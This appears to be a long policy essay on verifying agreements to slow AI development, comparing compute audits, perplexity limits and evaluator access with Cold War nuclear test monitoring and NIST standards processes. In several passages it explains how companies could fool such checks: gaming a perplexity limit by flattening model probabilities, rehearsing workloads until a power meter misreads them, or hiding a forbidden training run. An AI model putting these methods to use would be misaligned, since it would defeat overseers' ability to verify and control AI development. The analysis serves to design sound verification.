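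Lucid also relays Amodo's assessment that the field's algorithms have advanced well, but that most of the work of turning them into a deployed system is behind schedule, including physical security and ways to confirm that network taps are properly installed. Amodo said adversarial testing of recomputation hadn't begun. In the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, likewise concluded on 1 December that the tools weren't ready to deploy.

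More private test sites would help. Lucid Computing offers researchers free access to a cabinet in a commercial data centre in Sunnyvale, California, if they commit to publishing their results. But its *AI Infrastructure Field Guide* doesn't guarantee that the site will have AI chips, which most small research groups can't afford.

### Auditing the companies' accounts

Companies could report how they use their compute before any of this hardware is ready. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes regular reports that outside auditors check, ideally with government support. Lifland considers these reports necessary for almost any form of pacing short of switching off the chips. A company with unmonitored chips could easily break even a rule that only delays the internal use of a new model.

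In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) describe how a company could log the chip-hours, purpose, user, model and data for every job, then publish the share of compute that went to capability research. In their example, that share is 66% without pacing and 20% with it. They think the basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies a much stronger motive to cheat. They estimate that auditors could limit the error to about 6% with additional measures.

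If that means 6% of total compute, a company that reports 20% could be using 26%. That error might be acceptable in an agreement. But if capability research were capped at 5%, as the AI Futures Project suggests, the same error would let a company use more than double its allowance unnoticed. Private auditing may therefore be good enough to enforce a moderate slowdown well before it can enforce a strict one.

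### Perplexity as a limit

Compute accounts don't measure how capable the resulting models are. Jakub Pachocki proposed perplexity as a measure, and a limit on it would apply to the models themselves. According to The Next Web, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested on 30 November 2026 using perplexity to define agreed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability.

To calculate perplexity, a tester gives the model a text and notes the probability that the model assigned to each word that actually came next. For *n* words with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the formula is:

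Perplexity = (1 / (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ))^(1/*n*)

Suppose a model gives the four words of a short text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, and the fourth root of 256 is 4, so the model's perplexity is 4. On average, it was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. A stronger model that gives every word a probability of 1/2 has a perplexity of 2, which would break the limit if the companies had agreed not to go below 3.

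Jared Kaplan replied for Anthropic four days later and offered to work with OpenAI on the measure. But he argued that a limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which perplexity doesn't capture, and that the measure is easy to game.

In the example, the company could evade the limit by programming the stronger model to halve each of its probabilities and spread the remainder evenly over all the words in its vocabulary. The correct words would then get about 1/4 each, and the perplexity would rise to 4, safely above the limit. But the model would still rank the words in the same order, so a user who always took the most likely word would get the same text. An auditor would probably find this trick quickly if they could examine the model, but not if they received only the final number.

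Honest companies could also get different perplexities for equally good models, because each company divides text into tokens in its own way. If one model splits the four-word text into eight tokens instead of four and gives the whole text the same probability of 1/256, its perplexity per token is 2 instead of 4. The companies would have to agree on a common unit, such as perplexity per character, and on a test text that nobody has trained on.

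A limit would also have to cover models that a company keeps for its own use, which matter most for automated AI research. Brandon Houghton of OpenAI warned in his comment on the July statement that rules covering only public models could push the most advanced capabilities into private systems that few people could use or examine.

Companies can invent and criticise a metric within days, faster than a government agency is likely to. But they can't make the resulting figures credible on their own, because each company measures its own models and has a reason to report a number that looks harmless.

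### Evaluators need the company's permission

Independent evaluators such as METR are supposed to solve that problem. AVERI, a non-profit founded by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, promotes outside audits. It has proposed four levels of assurance, from an audit over a limited period to continuous checks that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors.

Current practice is closer to the bottom of that scale. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, outside evaluators often have few resources and can see little of how companies develop their models. Better tools could widen their access. At the workshop, Koen van der Veen of OpenMined presented one way to audit a model without the company handing it over or the auditor revealing the test questions, though the company still has to agree to the audit.

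The Associated Press reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what the company called a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how the communication with METR was done, and said that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three also said they feared that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

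It's unclear from the public accounts who is right. OpenAI may have had legitimate secrets to protect, and companies would be reluctant to let evaluators in if employees could tell them anything. Either way, OpenAI set the rules on what its staff could tell METR, investigated the alleged breach itself and decided the punishment. Employees at any AI company could reasonably conclude that it's safer to tell an evaluator too little than too much.

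A written agreement could reduce the problem by listing what an evaluator may see and protecting employees who answer its questions. Network taps and signed power readings would also help, because they provide evidence even if employees won't talk. But a company could still end the arrangement when the findings become awkward, unless a contract or law prevents it.

### Companies writing their own limits

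A company that designs its own limits has an obvious reason to make them loose, and it may also make them harder for its competitors to meet. Critics of the July statement raised this second worry, which economists call regulatory capture, where an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. In The AI Daily Brief's summary, the critics charge that the leading companies want the government to block anyone who isn't already at the frontier. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI signed the statement despite being, in his words, "firmly opposed to regulatory capture".

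Fixed costs are the simplest way to exclude rivals. An audit that costs $10 million a year would equal 0.05% of a large company's $20 billion compute budget, but 20% of a start-up's $50 million budget. A rule that applies only above a certain amount of compute would avoid most of this harm.

A common perplexity limit would help the followers at first, since they could catch up while the leaders wait. But companies would have to pass a safety test to go beyond the limit, and if the leaders write that test around methods they have already developed, newcomers could get stuck at the limit while the leaders move on.

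Companies can gain control over an industry standard without any law. Mueller and Yoo point out that CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips, became a standard through wide use alone. If one AI company's format for compute logs spread in the same way, its rivals would have to adapt their systems to a format they didn't help design.

One possible remedy is an independent board that writes the limits and chooses the auditors. But a board inside a company may not be able to enforce an unpopular decision. OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Altman in November 2023, and he returned within a week after most of the staff threatened to leave. A board that serves several companies would be harder for any one of them to control, although each could still withdraw from a voluntary scheme.

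Open publication offers more protection for the technical work. Amodo, for example, had to correct its first results on memory wiping because they left out part of the security requirement. It published the method along with the correction, so others could check the new figures. Lucid's promise to publish failures works the same way. But companies can't publish the customer data and research secrets in their compute logs, so someone they trust still has to inspect the logs.

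### Who pays the non-profits?

Philanthropists could make evaluators and researchers less dependent on the companies they examine. Some already pay for work on verification. For example, the organisers of the AViD workshop offered research grants, and the funder Coefficient Giving ran a programme to help people start organisations in the field.

However, Coefficient Giving's main backer, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. A donor with shares in an AI company could profit from a weak limit on AI development, or from a strict one that hurts competitors more. That is a reason to disclose such holdings, but not evidence that a donor has influenced a design. Companies like Amodo and Lucid, which build the tools, have commercial interests too, because a law requiring verification devices would bring them customers.

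A non-profit with several funders can more easily refuse an unreasonable demand from any one of them. Having several funders helps much less if they all hold shares in the same few companies. Public money wouldn't create this conflict of interest, which is an argument for a government to pay part of the cost even if private organisations build all the tools.

### Which jobs private builders already do

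Of the eight jobs a government could do, private organisations have gone furthest with designing and building. They have also begun to fund research and bring people together. Two non-profits, FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, organised the AViD workshop without waiting for a government to do it. Neither the funding nor the meetings have yet led to a test on anything close to a frontier data centre.

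The private sector and government share the work of attacking the designs. Lucid built its system privately, but a government-funded institute will try to break it. Certification has barely started because no device is finished. METR could eventually vouch for one, though it is unclear whether a foreign government would accept its word.

Private organisations already control some of what verification depends on. When an AI chip produces a certificate showing what code it is running, the verifier has to trust the chip's designer, its manufacturer and how they manage the secret keys. Lucid's design combines these certificates with other evidence, so that cheating doesn't become easy if one safeguard fails.

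Nobody has taken on the job of stating what the tools must verify. Amodo Design asks companies and governments which claims they most need to verify, because some of its tools would work for only one kind of claim. AI companies can answer that question for a voluntary slowdown among themselves, but only governments can say what they would accept in a treaty.

Each company can also slow its own development, but it can't make the others do the same. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic called for binding regulation in her comment on the July statement, writing that the risks are "too consequential to be left to voluntary industry commitments alone".

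## What does the history of nuclear test monitoring show?

Supporters of AI verification often cite the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union learned to monitor each other's nuclear tests. Amodo Design names two government-run projects as models for its field, Project Vela and the Joint Verification Experiment. But in 1986, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental non-profit, put American seismometers near the main Soviet test site, which neither government had managed to arrange.

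### Telling a test from an earthquake

An underground nuclear explosion sends waves through the earth that instruments can record thousands of kilometres away. Earthquakes do too, and every day many of them produce signals as strong as those of a small nuclear test.

Explosions and earthquakes produce different seismic waves. An explosion pushes outwards in all directions, so it mainly produces compressional waves, which squeeze and stretch the rock along their path. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slip past each other and produce strong shear waves, which move the rock from side to side. Seismologists could also rule out a test for more than 90% of seismic events in the Soviet Union because the events were too deep or in an implausible place.

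Small explosions were harder to identify because their signals were weaker and a cheating country could disguise them. It could set off the bomb during an earthquake, pass it off as a mining blast, or muffle it in a large cavern. American opponents of a test ban claimed that a cavern could weaken the signal 300-fold. Three physicists who worked on arms control in the 1980s call that figure exaggerated (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026, *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race*). Inspectors could have visited the sites of suspicious events, but the Soviet government distrusted the American demand for many visits each year. The 1963 treaty therefore banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left underground tests legal.

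Government scientists weren't neutral on the technical questions. When experts from the two countries met in 1959, they interpreted the data along national lines, and the Americans stressed the limits of monitoring. *Seismic verification of underground explosions*, a paper from the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, later called a verifiable ban on all tests "a contradiction in terms", because no technology could rule out every very small explosion. That is true, but no treaty could meet such a standard. The practical question was whether a country could gain much from tests too small to detect.

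### Project Vela

The US Defense Department began its research programme on 2 September 1959, on the advice of a panel of seismologists. It gave the money to the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, now DARPA), which paid the Air Force to do the research. According to the National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997), the aims were to detect smaller explosions, distinguish them from earthquakes, locate them more accurately, and develop methods for inspecting suspicious sites.

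Vela's satellites carried sensors to detect explosions in space and the atmosphere. The programme also paid for large groups of seismometers and, as DARPA's *Vela* describes, a worldwide network of standardised instruments. Universities did much of the basic research, and ARPA gave them about $6 million a year for it until 1983.

The government spent $202 million on seismology for test monitoring before 1970, and ARPA's yearly seismic budgets from 1970 to 1987 add up to another $262 million. Neither figure is adjusted for inflation. Funding fell from $31 million in 1970 to $8 million in 1979, then rose to $18 million in 1982. ARPA's formal role lasted until 1996.

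The satellites were useful almost at once. Robert Sproull, a former director of ARPA, said in an interview on the history of DARPA that the agency's work helped the armed services accept the 1963 treaty. He called the underground part of Vela "at that time irrelevant", since the treaty didn't cover underground tests, but said it became very important later. *Seismology in Support of Negotiation, Implementation, and Verification of Nuclear Test Ban Treaties*, a conference session description, credits Defense Department bodies led by DARPA with developing the technical basis for all American test-ban negotiations.

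By the time the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting the size of underground tests in 1974, the US government had been paying for this seismology for 15 years. Few companies or foundations would have been so patient. But the government also wanted to know what weapons the Soviet Union was testing, so it had a reason to pay even without a treaty. Intelligence agencies might support AI monitoring for the same reason, even if no agreement on pacing is in sight.

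### How large were the Soviet tests?

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Stations around the world could easily detect and identify an explosion of that size, so the dispute shifted to whether they could measure its power accurately enough to check compliance.

Seismologists measured the magnitude *M* of the waves and used it to work out the explosive power, or yield, *q*:

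*M* = *A* + *B* log *q* + bias correction

They calculated *A* and *B* from earlier explosions of known yield, mainly American tests in Nevada. The correction was necessary because hot rock deep under Nevada weakens the waves, while the rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan transmits them well, so the same bomb looks larger in Kazakhstan. American scientists had known about the problem since the 1960s, when the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska.

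*The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) traces years of unfounded accusations to this correction. In 1977 the scientific panel of the Air Force's monitoring centre agreed to introduce a correction, but chose a value only about half as large as the data suggested, to avoid underestimating Soviet tests. From 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations of the 150-kiloton limit. With the best estimate of the correction, a few tests still appeared to exceed the limit, but no more than random error would explain.

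Officials also misrepresented the random error. They described American measurements as accurate within a factor of two, which means that 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Pentagon witnesses told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might really have been 300, treating the whole margin as room for cheating. But a country that tested a 300-kiloton bomb would have had only about a 1 in 40 chance of a reading of 150 or less, and the same chance of a reading above 600.

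Seismologists could reduce the error by combining different types of wave. If each of *Z* independent methods is accurate within a factor of *K*, the combined estimate is accurate within a factor of *K*^(1/√*Z*). Three methods that are each accurate within a factor of 2 give a combined factor of about 1.5, which narrows the range for a 150-kiloton test to between 100 and 225 kilotons. Some of the extra waves are weak or don't travel well under oceans, so combining them worked better with stations inside the Soviet Union.

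Van der Vink and Paine conclude that the agencies judging whether a treaty could be verified had a conflict of interest, because they opposed further limits on testing. Both writers had interests of their own, since Paine worked for the NRDC and van der Vink for IRIS, a university consortium that later ran stations in the Soviet Union. However, Congress's Office of Technology Assessment also found no technical basis for the charge of violations. A government department that wants faster AI development could face a similar conflict if it had to judge whether pacing tools work.

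### The non-profit in Kazakhstan

In 1979 the United States proposed a single American station in the Russian city of Obninsk. The Soviet government accepted, but by then the United States had tightened its export controls in response to the Soviet intervention in Afghanistan and decided it couldn't supply the equipment.

The next opportunity came in August 1985, when the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, suspended Soviet nuclear tests. President Ronald Reagan declined to do the same. That October, Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist who advised Gorbachev, suggested that private donors fund a non-governmental laboratory to detect explosions. Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the NRDC, was independently working on a similar plan and presented it in Moscow in May 1986. Velikhov got government approval over a weekend. On 28 May the NRDC and the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed to set up three monitoring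 stations around each country's main test site.

Cochran (1987) reports in *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* that the NRDC raised about $1 million in three weeks and got an export licence in little more than a week. Its chairman's connections in the Reagan administration helped with the permits. The first station opened on 9 July, six weeks after the signing, and all three stations, about 200 kilometres from the test site, were running by the end of August.

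The teams started with portable seismometers, mostly on loan from the Scripps Institution of Oceanography. Scripps then bought more than $600,000 worth of better equipment, including custom-made sensors for high-frequency waves, which help distinguish explosions from earthquakes. The sensors went into boreholes 70 to 100 metres deep, away from surface noise. *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* (Berger, Brune and colleagues, 1987) describes a system that sampled the signals 250 times a second. Foundations such as MacArthur and Carnegie provided most of the money. The Natural Resources Defense Council's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) put the cost of the first year at $2.4 million.

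The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Test Monitor Finds Going Smooth in Soviet Union* (1986) reported that the portable instruments recorded an American test in Nevada on 17 July. Seismic waves weaken by the same amount in either direction between the two sites, and the US government knew the yields of its own tests, so such recordings could show how large the disputed correction to estimates of Soviet tests should be. Cochran said the preliminary analysis was consistent with Soviet compliance.

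In September 1987 the Soviet side set off three chemical explosions near the test site, two of 10 tons and one of 20. The scientists had designed them to resemble a one-kiloton nuclear test muffled in a cavern, and all three stations picked up strong signals. Waves from an earthquake south of New Zealand began arriving about a minute before those from one explosion, but the two were easy to tell apart. According to Physics Today's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Agreements Yield New Seismic Data* (1987), the project's research leader, Charles Archambeau, concluded that stations could detect a muffled one-kiloton test near the site from well over 1,000 kilometres away. Other seismologists wanted data from more of the Soviet Union before drawing conclusions about a nationwide network.

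### How the two governments limited the project

The Reagan administration allowed the equipment to leave the country but made it hard for Soviet seismologists to enter the United States. It said they could visit the Nevada stations only if they first watched an American nuclear test and a demonstration of CORRTEX, its preferred measuring method. The Soviet government refused to let them watch either. The seismologists got seven-day visas and had to choose the Nevada sites while in California, using slides, maps and rock samples.

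Richard Perle, a US assistant secretary of defense, publicly criticised the project, but the NRDC reported "quiet encouragement" from others in the executive branch. The NRDC said it wanted to hand the project over to the US government.

The Soviet government imposed its own restrictions. After it resumed nuclear testing in February 1987, a military official flew to each station before every test to shut down and seal the instruments. The instruments were off for about half of the next two months, partly because the team had trouble getting back to restart them. The Soviet side argued that the project was meant to verify a ban, not measure legal tests. A second agreement, in June 1987, allowed recordings of Soviet nuclear tests, but only from five stations more than 1,000 kilometres away. The shutdowns also unintentionally gave the NRDC advance notice of tests that the Soviet Union hadn't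 previously announced.

### What the project changed

In August 1986 the US House of Representatives voted to cut off funding for a year for all but the smallest nuclear tests. Paine, who had worked on the measure as a congressional staff member, recalls in Columbia University's *Christopher Paine Oral History* that the vote surprised even supporters of a test ban. The NRDC thought its project had influenced key moderates by suggesting that Soviet attitudes to verification had changed. The measure didn't survive negotiations with the Senate.

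In 1987 members of Congress proposed that the US Geological Survey, a federal agency, continue the work with 12 stations in the Soviet Union. The White House rejected the idea while complaining that seismologists lacked data from there. But in April 1988, less than two years after the NRDC's first station opened, the Geological Survey and IRIS started a larger joint programme with the Soviet Academy, with plans for about 20 stations.

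The project's contribution to the end of testing is harder to judge. In 1992 Congress forced a halt to American tests, and in 1996 negotiators completed a treaty banning all nuclear tests. The treaty has not entered into force, because nine of the countries that must ratify it, including the United States, haven't done so. The Russian writers Amramina and Pilipenko, in *Советско-американский проект* ("The Soviet–American project"), credit the scientists with getting stalled negotiations moving. Physics Today wrote more cautiously in 1987 that the project "may have helped". That caution seems justified, since the Cold War was ending and protests in Kazakhstan were also pushing the Soviet Union to stop testing there.

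### The governments' own experiment

In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other measure one of its nuclear tests on site. The American method, CORRTEX, uses an electrical cable in a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and instruments calculate the yield from how fast it shortens. An error of one metre in the distance between the cable and the bomb can change the estimate for a 150-kiloton explosion by about 50 kilotons.

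At the American test in Nevada, CORRTEX gave readings of 155 to 163 kilotons, above the treaty limit of 150. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that Soviet seismologists had measured 140 kilotons from far away, and that the Americans' favoured method had found an American "violation". US officials said the test was below the limit. CORRTEX's readings were within its stated margin of about 30%, but they gave little support to the claim that it was much better than seismology.

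The experiment still achieved things that the NRDC could not. Only governments could let foreign scientists put a cable beside a live nuclear bomb, or negotiate the rules for doing so under a treaty. The Soviet Union also gave the United States the yields of five past tests as part of the ratification process. In September 1990 the US Senate unanimously approved the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, 16 years after its signing.

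But CORRTEX could not monitor secret tests, because someone has to prepare its cable before the explosion. The US government also refused to publish the yields that the Soviet Union had shared, even though the Soviet Union had reportedly agreed to their release, so independent seismologists could not use them to check the American estimates.

### What the non-profit needed from the state

The NRDC went where American officials wouldn't, but it relied on science the government had already paid for. The United States spent about $448 million on seismology for test detection from 1959 to 1986. The NRDC's first-year budget was about half a percent of that. It could hire experienced university researchers and order suitable instruments at short notice because the field already existed. A National Science Foundation grant, listed in the research grant database Grantome, also helped pay for the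 analysis.

The Soviet state's consent mattered even more. On the day the first station opened, the Communist Party's leadership passed a resolution, the CPSU Central Committee's *On building seismic stations in close vicinity to the USSR and USA* (1986). The leadership told the Academy to assemble a team, the foreign ministry to inform the Americans of the government's support, and the party's propaganda department to arrange coverage in *Pravda* and on television. The NRDC's partner was at most nominally private, and the project served Gorbachev's campaign for a test ban.

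That route worked under particular political conditions. In *The paradox of state strength*, Evangelista (1995) finds that international disarmament campaigners had considerable influence on Soviet policy in the 1980s, but were less effective after the political system changed in 1989, even though they had more freedom to promote their ideas. An American non-profit that wanted to test verification devices in China today would similarly need a partner with access to the country's leaders, and those leaders would have to want the tests to succeed.

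### Where the parallel with AI fails

The greatest difference between monitoring nuclear tests and monitoring AI training is how much can be learned from a distance. In 1985 instruments in Norway recorded a quarter-kiloton explosion at the Soviet test site 3,800 kilometres away, and the Soviet government could not stop the seismic waves from crossing its border. An outsider may be able to find a data centre by its heat and heavy electricity use, but these signs don't reliably show whether it is training a model, or which one.

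AI verification devices therefore have to go inside the building. Amodo proposes "structured transparency", in which the parties agree on a few claims that outsiders may check, while the model, the training data and the customers' data stay secret. The NRDC asked for much less access. Its seismometers were about 200 kilometres from the bombs and couldn't reveal how the bombs were built, yet the Soviet government still switched the seismometers off during tests. An AI company would have to let a verifier attach equipment to the cables that carry its most valuable secrets.

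Monitoring warheads is a closer comparison. In July 1989 Velikhov and Cochran's teams tested radiation detectors on a nuclear-armed Soviet cruiser, as von Hippel and colleagues recount. A detector on a helicopter could pick up neutrons from a warhead at up to 70 metres. Inspectors that close might learn secrets about the weapon, and this problem later led governments to build inspection equipment jointly.

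Nuclear tests were also rare. The two countries carried out about 500 underground explosions in the 14 years before the Senate approved the threshold treaty, or roughly 36 a year, and each happened at a single moment. AI chips, by contrast, run continuously, and a company could spread a forbidden training run over months of permitted work.

An AI company could also practise cheating. With its own copy of a power meter, it could try thousands of workloads in private until it found one that the meter misread, so a predictable error in a pacing tool would make cheating easier. A country that wanted to test too large a bomb couldn't rehearse without causing more explosions for others to measure. Random error also deterred cheating, because the country couldn't know whether the error would make the bomb look smaller or larger.

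Calibration for AI monitoring would not last as long either. The rock under Kazakhstan stays the same, so measurements from 1986 were still useful years later. New AI chips differ in power use and network traffic, and better training methods produce stronger models from the same number of chip-hours. Verifiers would therefore have to keep revising both their instruments and the limits.

AI verification is easier to test than nuclear monitoring was in one respect, because American companies own many of the most important data centres. A non-profit can run a trial with one company's permission, without visas or a decision by a foreign government. But the NRDC could open its first station in six weeks because suitable seismometers already existed after 27 years of public funding, and most AI verification tools don't have working prototypes yet. A new DARPA programme of the kind IFP proposes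 could help to develop them, but it will have less than 27 years to do so if the employees who signed the July statement are right about the speed of automated research.

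## Would government involvement delay the work?

Government involvement can delay the work in three ways. Procedures can be slow, because officials have to secure a budget, hire staff, sign contracts and obtain security clearances before the engineering starts. A new president or adviser can drop what the last one began. Officials who want their country to win the AI race can also hold a tool back on purpose. More money helps with slow hiring, but not with deliberate obstruction.

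In *Radical Optionality*, legal researchers Winter and Bullock argue that a government takes so long to build the ability to govern AI that it has to begin before the risks are clear. They see this as a reason to start early rather than stay out. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), has warned that government policy can change direction. She wrote that a principle in an executive order is "only as durable as the administration that issued it", in remarks quoted in The Week's *Can we really put the brakes on AI development?*

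### Would officials stall on purpose?

The idea that officials would deliberately stall pacing tools is inferred mainly from how the White House handled a much milder measure. In May 2026 President Trump was due to sign an order on government testing of new AI models. He postponed the ceremony because he was concerned that the policy could weaken America's technological lead, and signed a similar order less than two weeks later, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump signs an executive order to vet top AI models* (2026). The legal publication Lawfare says the worry was that a voluntary review would turn into a licensing system, slow American AI and give China the lead. One of its sources attributed the postponement to Trump's dislike of regulation.

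The delay also gave opponents time to weaken the order. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that David Sacks, by then a former White House adviser, got the testing period shortened to 30 days and kept the scheme voluntary, though others wanted it to be mandatory.

If fear of losing the race can delay a voluntary test, it could certainly delay a tool meant to slow AI development. Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) quotes the administration's July 2025 AI strategy as saying that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance". But an official who wants to win the race and thinks the United States is ahead might want an agreement that preserves the lead, and would then need tools to check that China is complying.

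### CAISI's money and staff

IFP wants CAISI, the AI testing centre, to co-lead IFP's proposed verification consortium. CAISI recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November.

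IFP recommends a minimum of $84 million a year and 184 staff for CAISI. It also cites the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, which suggested $50 million to $100 million. CAISI's $10 million is about 12% of IFP's minimum. At IFP's implied cost per person, that would pay for about 22 people. It would not buy the ideal cluster for testing verification prototypes, which might cost tens of millions.

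Administration officials have supported more money for CAISI for most of the year. In January Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, told a House hearing that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, then planned to raise the centre's budget from $11 million to $28 million in the fiscal year that began in October (NIST, 2026). That would still be only a third of IFP's figure, and the same budget request would cut NIST's laboratory programmes by about 14%.

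In late June a House committee advanced a bill to write CAISI into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). An authorisation only permits spending, and Congress has to provide the money in a separate law. Ten months after Kratsios spoke, the Associated Press still reported CAISI's budget as $10 million. The increase had supporters in both the White House and Congress, so ordinary procedure explains much of this delay.

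Besides costing the centre money, politics has disrupted its leadership and may have restricted what it publishes. A director hired in April lost the job within days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). On 26 June the Office of Senator Budd (2026) sent the White House a letter about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its test results.

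The centre's staff now report informally to a White House office. Critics told the Associated Press that this could lead the administration to alter or mute inconvenient findings, while others thought it might bring the centre more prominence and money. Either could happen. A company would find it hard to decide whether to lend CAISI expensive hardware for 18 months, because nobody can say who will be running the centre by then.

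### A deadline the government met

The June order shows that the US government can also work quickly. It directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA to design a voluntary framework under which companies would let the government test new models before release. The deadline was 1 August, 60 days after Trump signed the order (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026). On 3 August a White House official said the agencies had met it (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft, and a meeting with companies was due the next day.

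However, the White House would not disclose the framework's contents. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and on 13 October, when Conner noted in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that outsiders still didn't know which models it covered. Outsiders therefore have only the government's word that it was finished on time.

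The June order classifies the threshold that determines which models it covers, and officials share the figure with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". Similar secrecy would slow the work on pacing tools. If the government classified the required accuracy of a power meter, for example, an engineer without a security clearance couldn't tell whether a prototype was good enough.

The order also bypassed CAISI, the agency with the most relevant experience. CAISI had been testing models since the Biden administration, but the order doesn't mention it. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) reports that CAISI had to withdraw an announcement of new testing agreements while the White House worked out the order. This change of political direction happened under the same president.

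### What has happened since July?

No US agency appears to have announced funding for pacing tools in the four months after the employees' statement. In August IFP wrote that no organisation had a mandate to ensure verification technology would be ready if governments needed it soon. In September senators had three AI bills, including John Kennedy's for a "kill switch" and Bernie Sanders's to ban superintelligence. None had a timetable for a vote, according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026). *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington* (Nix, 2026) found little agreement among lawmakers on what to do.

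The administration has ordered more studies. On 5 October it put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a task force that has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026). If the 120 days began with the announcement, the report is due in early February 2027, about six months after the employees' statement. The report might not recommend any tools.

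The November elections could affect funding before they affect policy. Democrats won both houses of Congress and take control in January 2027. The AI publication Transformer judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely but would still need Trump's signature. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) quotes the technology governance expert Nuala O'Connor, who sees support in both parties for safety requirements and possibly for independent testing.

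Congress could put money for verification into a large spending bill, which a president is less likely to veto than a separate AI law. On the normal calendar, the new majority's first full budget takes effect in October 2027, 14 months after the employees asked for help. Congress could act sooner by adding money to the current year's budget. But the agencies would still have to hire staff and award contracts, and an unwilling administration could delay both.

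### How long did NIST's cipher competitions take?

NIST has twice run open competitions to choose the methods that protect much of the world's digital communication. Like pacing tools, these methods have to withstand skilled attackers, and people who don't trust each other have to accept them.

The first competition chose the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a cipher for scrambling data. The old US standard had keys so short that a purpose-built machine could find one in less than three days by trying every possibility. NIST called for replacements on 12 September 1997 and gave designers nine months to enter. It accepted 15 designs and published them so that anyone could look for weaknesses. Cryptographers found serious flaws in one entry, Magenta, at the conference where its designers presented it.

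In August 1999 NIST reduced the field to five candidates. It chose the winner, a Belgian design called Rijndael, in October 2000 and published the final standard on 26 November 2001. The process took four years and two months. Over the next two decades, cryptographers found no practical attack on the full cipher.

In the second competition, NIST looked for methods that could withstand a future quantum computer. It issued the call on 20 December 2016, received 82 submissions and accepted 69 as complete. It narrowed these to 26 in January 2019, then to seven finalists and eight alternates in July 2020. Two years later it chose four, and it published the first three standards on 13 August 2024, about seven years and eight months after the call.

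Much of that time was useful. In February 2022 the cryptographer Ward Beullens showed that a laptop could break the smallest version of Rainbow, one of the seven finalists, in a weekend. That July Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke the smallest version of SIKE, which NIST had just kept for further study, in about an hour on a single processor core. If the competition had moved as fast as the AES process, it would have ended in February 2021, a year before Beullens showed his attack on Rainbow.

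But NIST spent only part of the time looking for weaknesses. After choosing the winners, it took another 14 months to finish the AES standard and 25 months to finish the first quantum-resistant ones, just over a quarter of the total in each case. Some of this work was technical, because a standard has to be precise enough for different companies' products to work together. Two companies testing a prototype in their own data centres could begin without a finished standard.

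A pacing tool could also go into use earlier in its development than a cipher. An attacker can store encrypted messages today and read them once somebody breaks the cipher, so a flaw found late exposes years of old secrets. If somebody finds a flaw in a power meter, the operator may have been cheating since it was installed, but engineers can replace the meter and inspectors can look more closely at that period. It therefore makes sense to release meters and logging software early and improve them in use. Functions built into chips need more caution, because a flaw in the circuits may remain until the owner replaces the chip.

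The open process also let outsiders examine the designs themselves, which a faster, closed one might not have. They had good reason to want this, because NIST had once published a random-number standard that the NSA was widely suspected of weakening.

### How did Operation Warp Speed go faster?

The US government announced Operation Warp Speed, its COVID-19 vaccine programme, on 15 May 2020. Regulators authorised the first vaccine for emergency use 210 days later, on 11 December, although new vaccines had usually taken years to develop.

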